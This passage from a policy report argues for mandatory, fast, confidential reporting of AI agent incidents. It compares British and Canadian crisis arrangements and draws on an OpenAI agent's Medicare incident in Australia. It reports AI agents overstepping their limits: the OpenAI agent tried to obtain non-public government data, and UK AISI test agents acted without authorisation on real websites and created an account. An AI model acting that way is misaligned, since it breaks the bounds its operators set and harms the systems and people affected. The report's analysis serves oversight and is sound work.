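Britain and Canada have general crisis arrangements that they could use for an AI incident. In Britain, one department normally leads on each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, when several departments have to act together. In Canada, Public Safety Canada coordinates the federal response to emergencies, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security provides technical help with cyber incidents. Neither country appears to have published an AI crisis plan or a threshold for declaring an AI crisis.

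Britain seems somewhat better prepared, because it has more experience testing frontier models and is already working on ways to contain autonomous AI. Outsiders can't tell from Canada's 2025 exercise who would be in charge in 2026.

Neither country is known to have a general rule that would have forced OpenAI to report a similar incident. Their privacy laws require organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but the agent apparently saw no personal data, and OpenAI did not hold the files.

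UK AISI also had to report an incident of its own, after agents took unauthorised actions on real websites during its tests in July. It told GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, before publishing a report on 4 August, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created and worked with the institute to notify affected users. The process took at most about five weeks, compared with OpenAI's 84 days. The institute's task was somewhat easier, because it was running a small test, while OpenAI had to search billions of old runs.

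Britain and Canada already plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, but regular exchanges are a poor substitute for urgent warnings. If an AI agent exploits a flaw in software that several governments use, the first government affected needs to warn the others within hours, and its duty officer needs to know whom to call.

### Mandatory or voluntary notification

Voluntary disclosure has been slow across the industry. The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming numbers,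 but the true record could be worse because its count can't include incidents that companies never disclosed.

If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare incident within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have known by about 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed the incident, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to monitor agents.

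Fast reports can be wrong, as the Australian government's early statements show. In September Marles said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", but the documents tabled in November show that it had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. The risk of such a mistake would still have been a poor reason to keep quiet in September.

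Regulators can handle uncertainty by asking for two reports. In the first, due within a day or two, the developer would say which system the agent touched, when it happened and whom to call, and could mark anything it had not confirmed. In the second, due weeks later, it would explain the cause. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, suggests a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Allies could then compare incidents from different companies.

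Reports can also expose weaknesses. OpenAI's email of 10 September described a flaw that Services Australia had not yet fixed, and publicising the flaw that day could have helped attackers. Government staff also worried that the company would announce the incident before they were ready. These concerns are a good reason to tell the government in confidence first and the public after the repair, but not a strong reason to keep the incident secret from everyone. A central store of such reports would attract hackers, so it should contain no more technical detail than officials need.

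The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. If developers had to report every odd action by an agent, officials might miss the serious ones. According to Eurasia Review and ExecutiveGov, US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that advise developers to notify the government of "control incidents", defined as significant uninstructed actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or human oversight. The Medicare incident would probably fit that definition, but a rule based on deaths, stolen personal data or large financial losses would not have covered it.

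A penalty for harm can discourage a company from looking for it. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching old records, and a company that feared prosecution might search less thoroughly. Recommendation 4 would help by protecting developers that disclose incidents. The proposed criminal offence could undermine that protection unless the law makes clear that an honest, timely report counts in the company's favour. Protection shouldn't be absolute, because a company could then escape the consequences of a disaster it had recklessly caused just by reporting it.

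OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a mandatory reporting law. They may hope for a mild one, but their support makes it harder to argue that such a law is unworkable. Requiring a short, confidential first report seems clearly better than letting companies decide whether to report. Australia would also need someone to read each report on the day it arrives.
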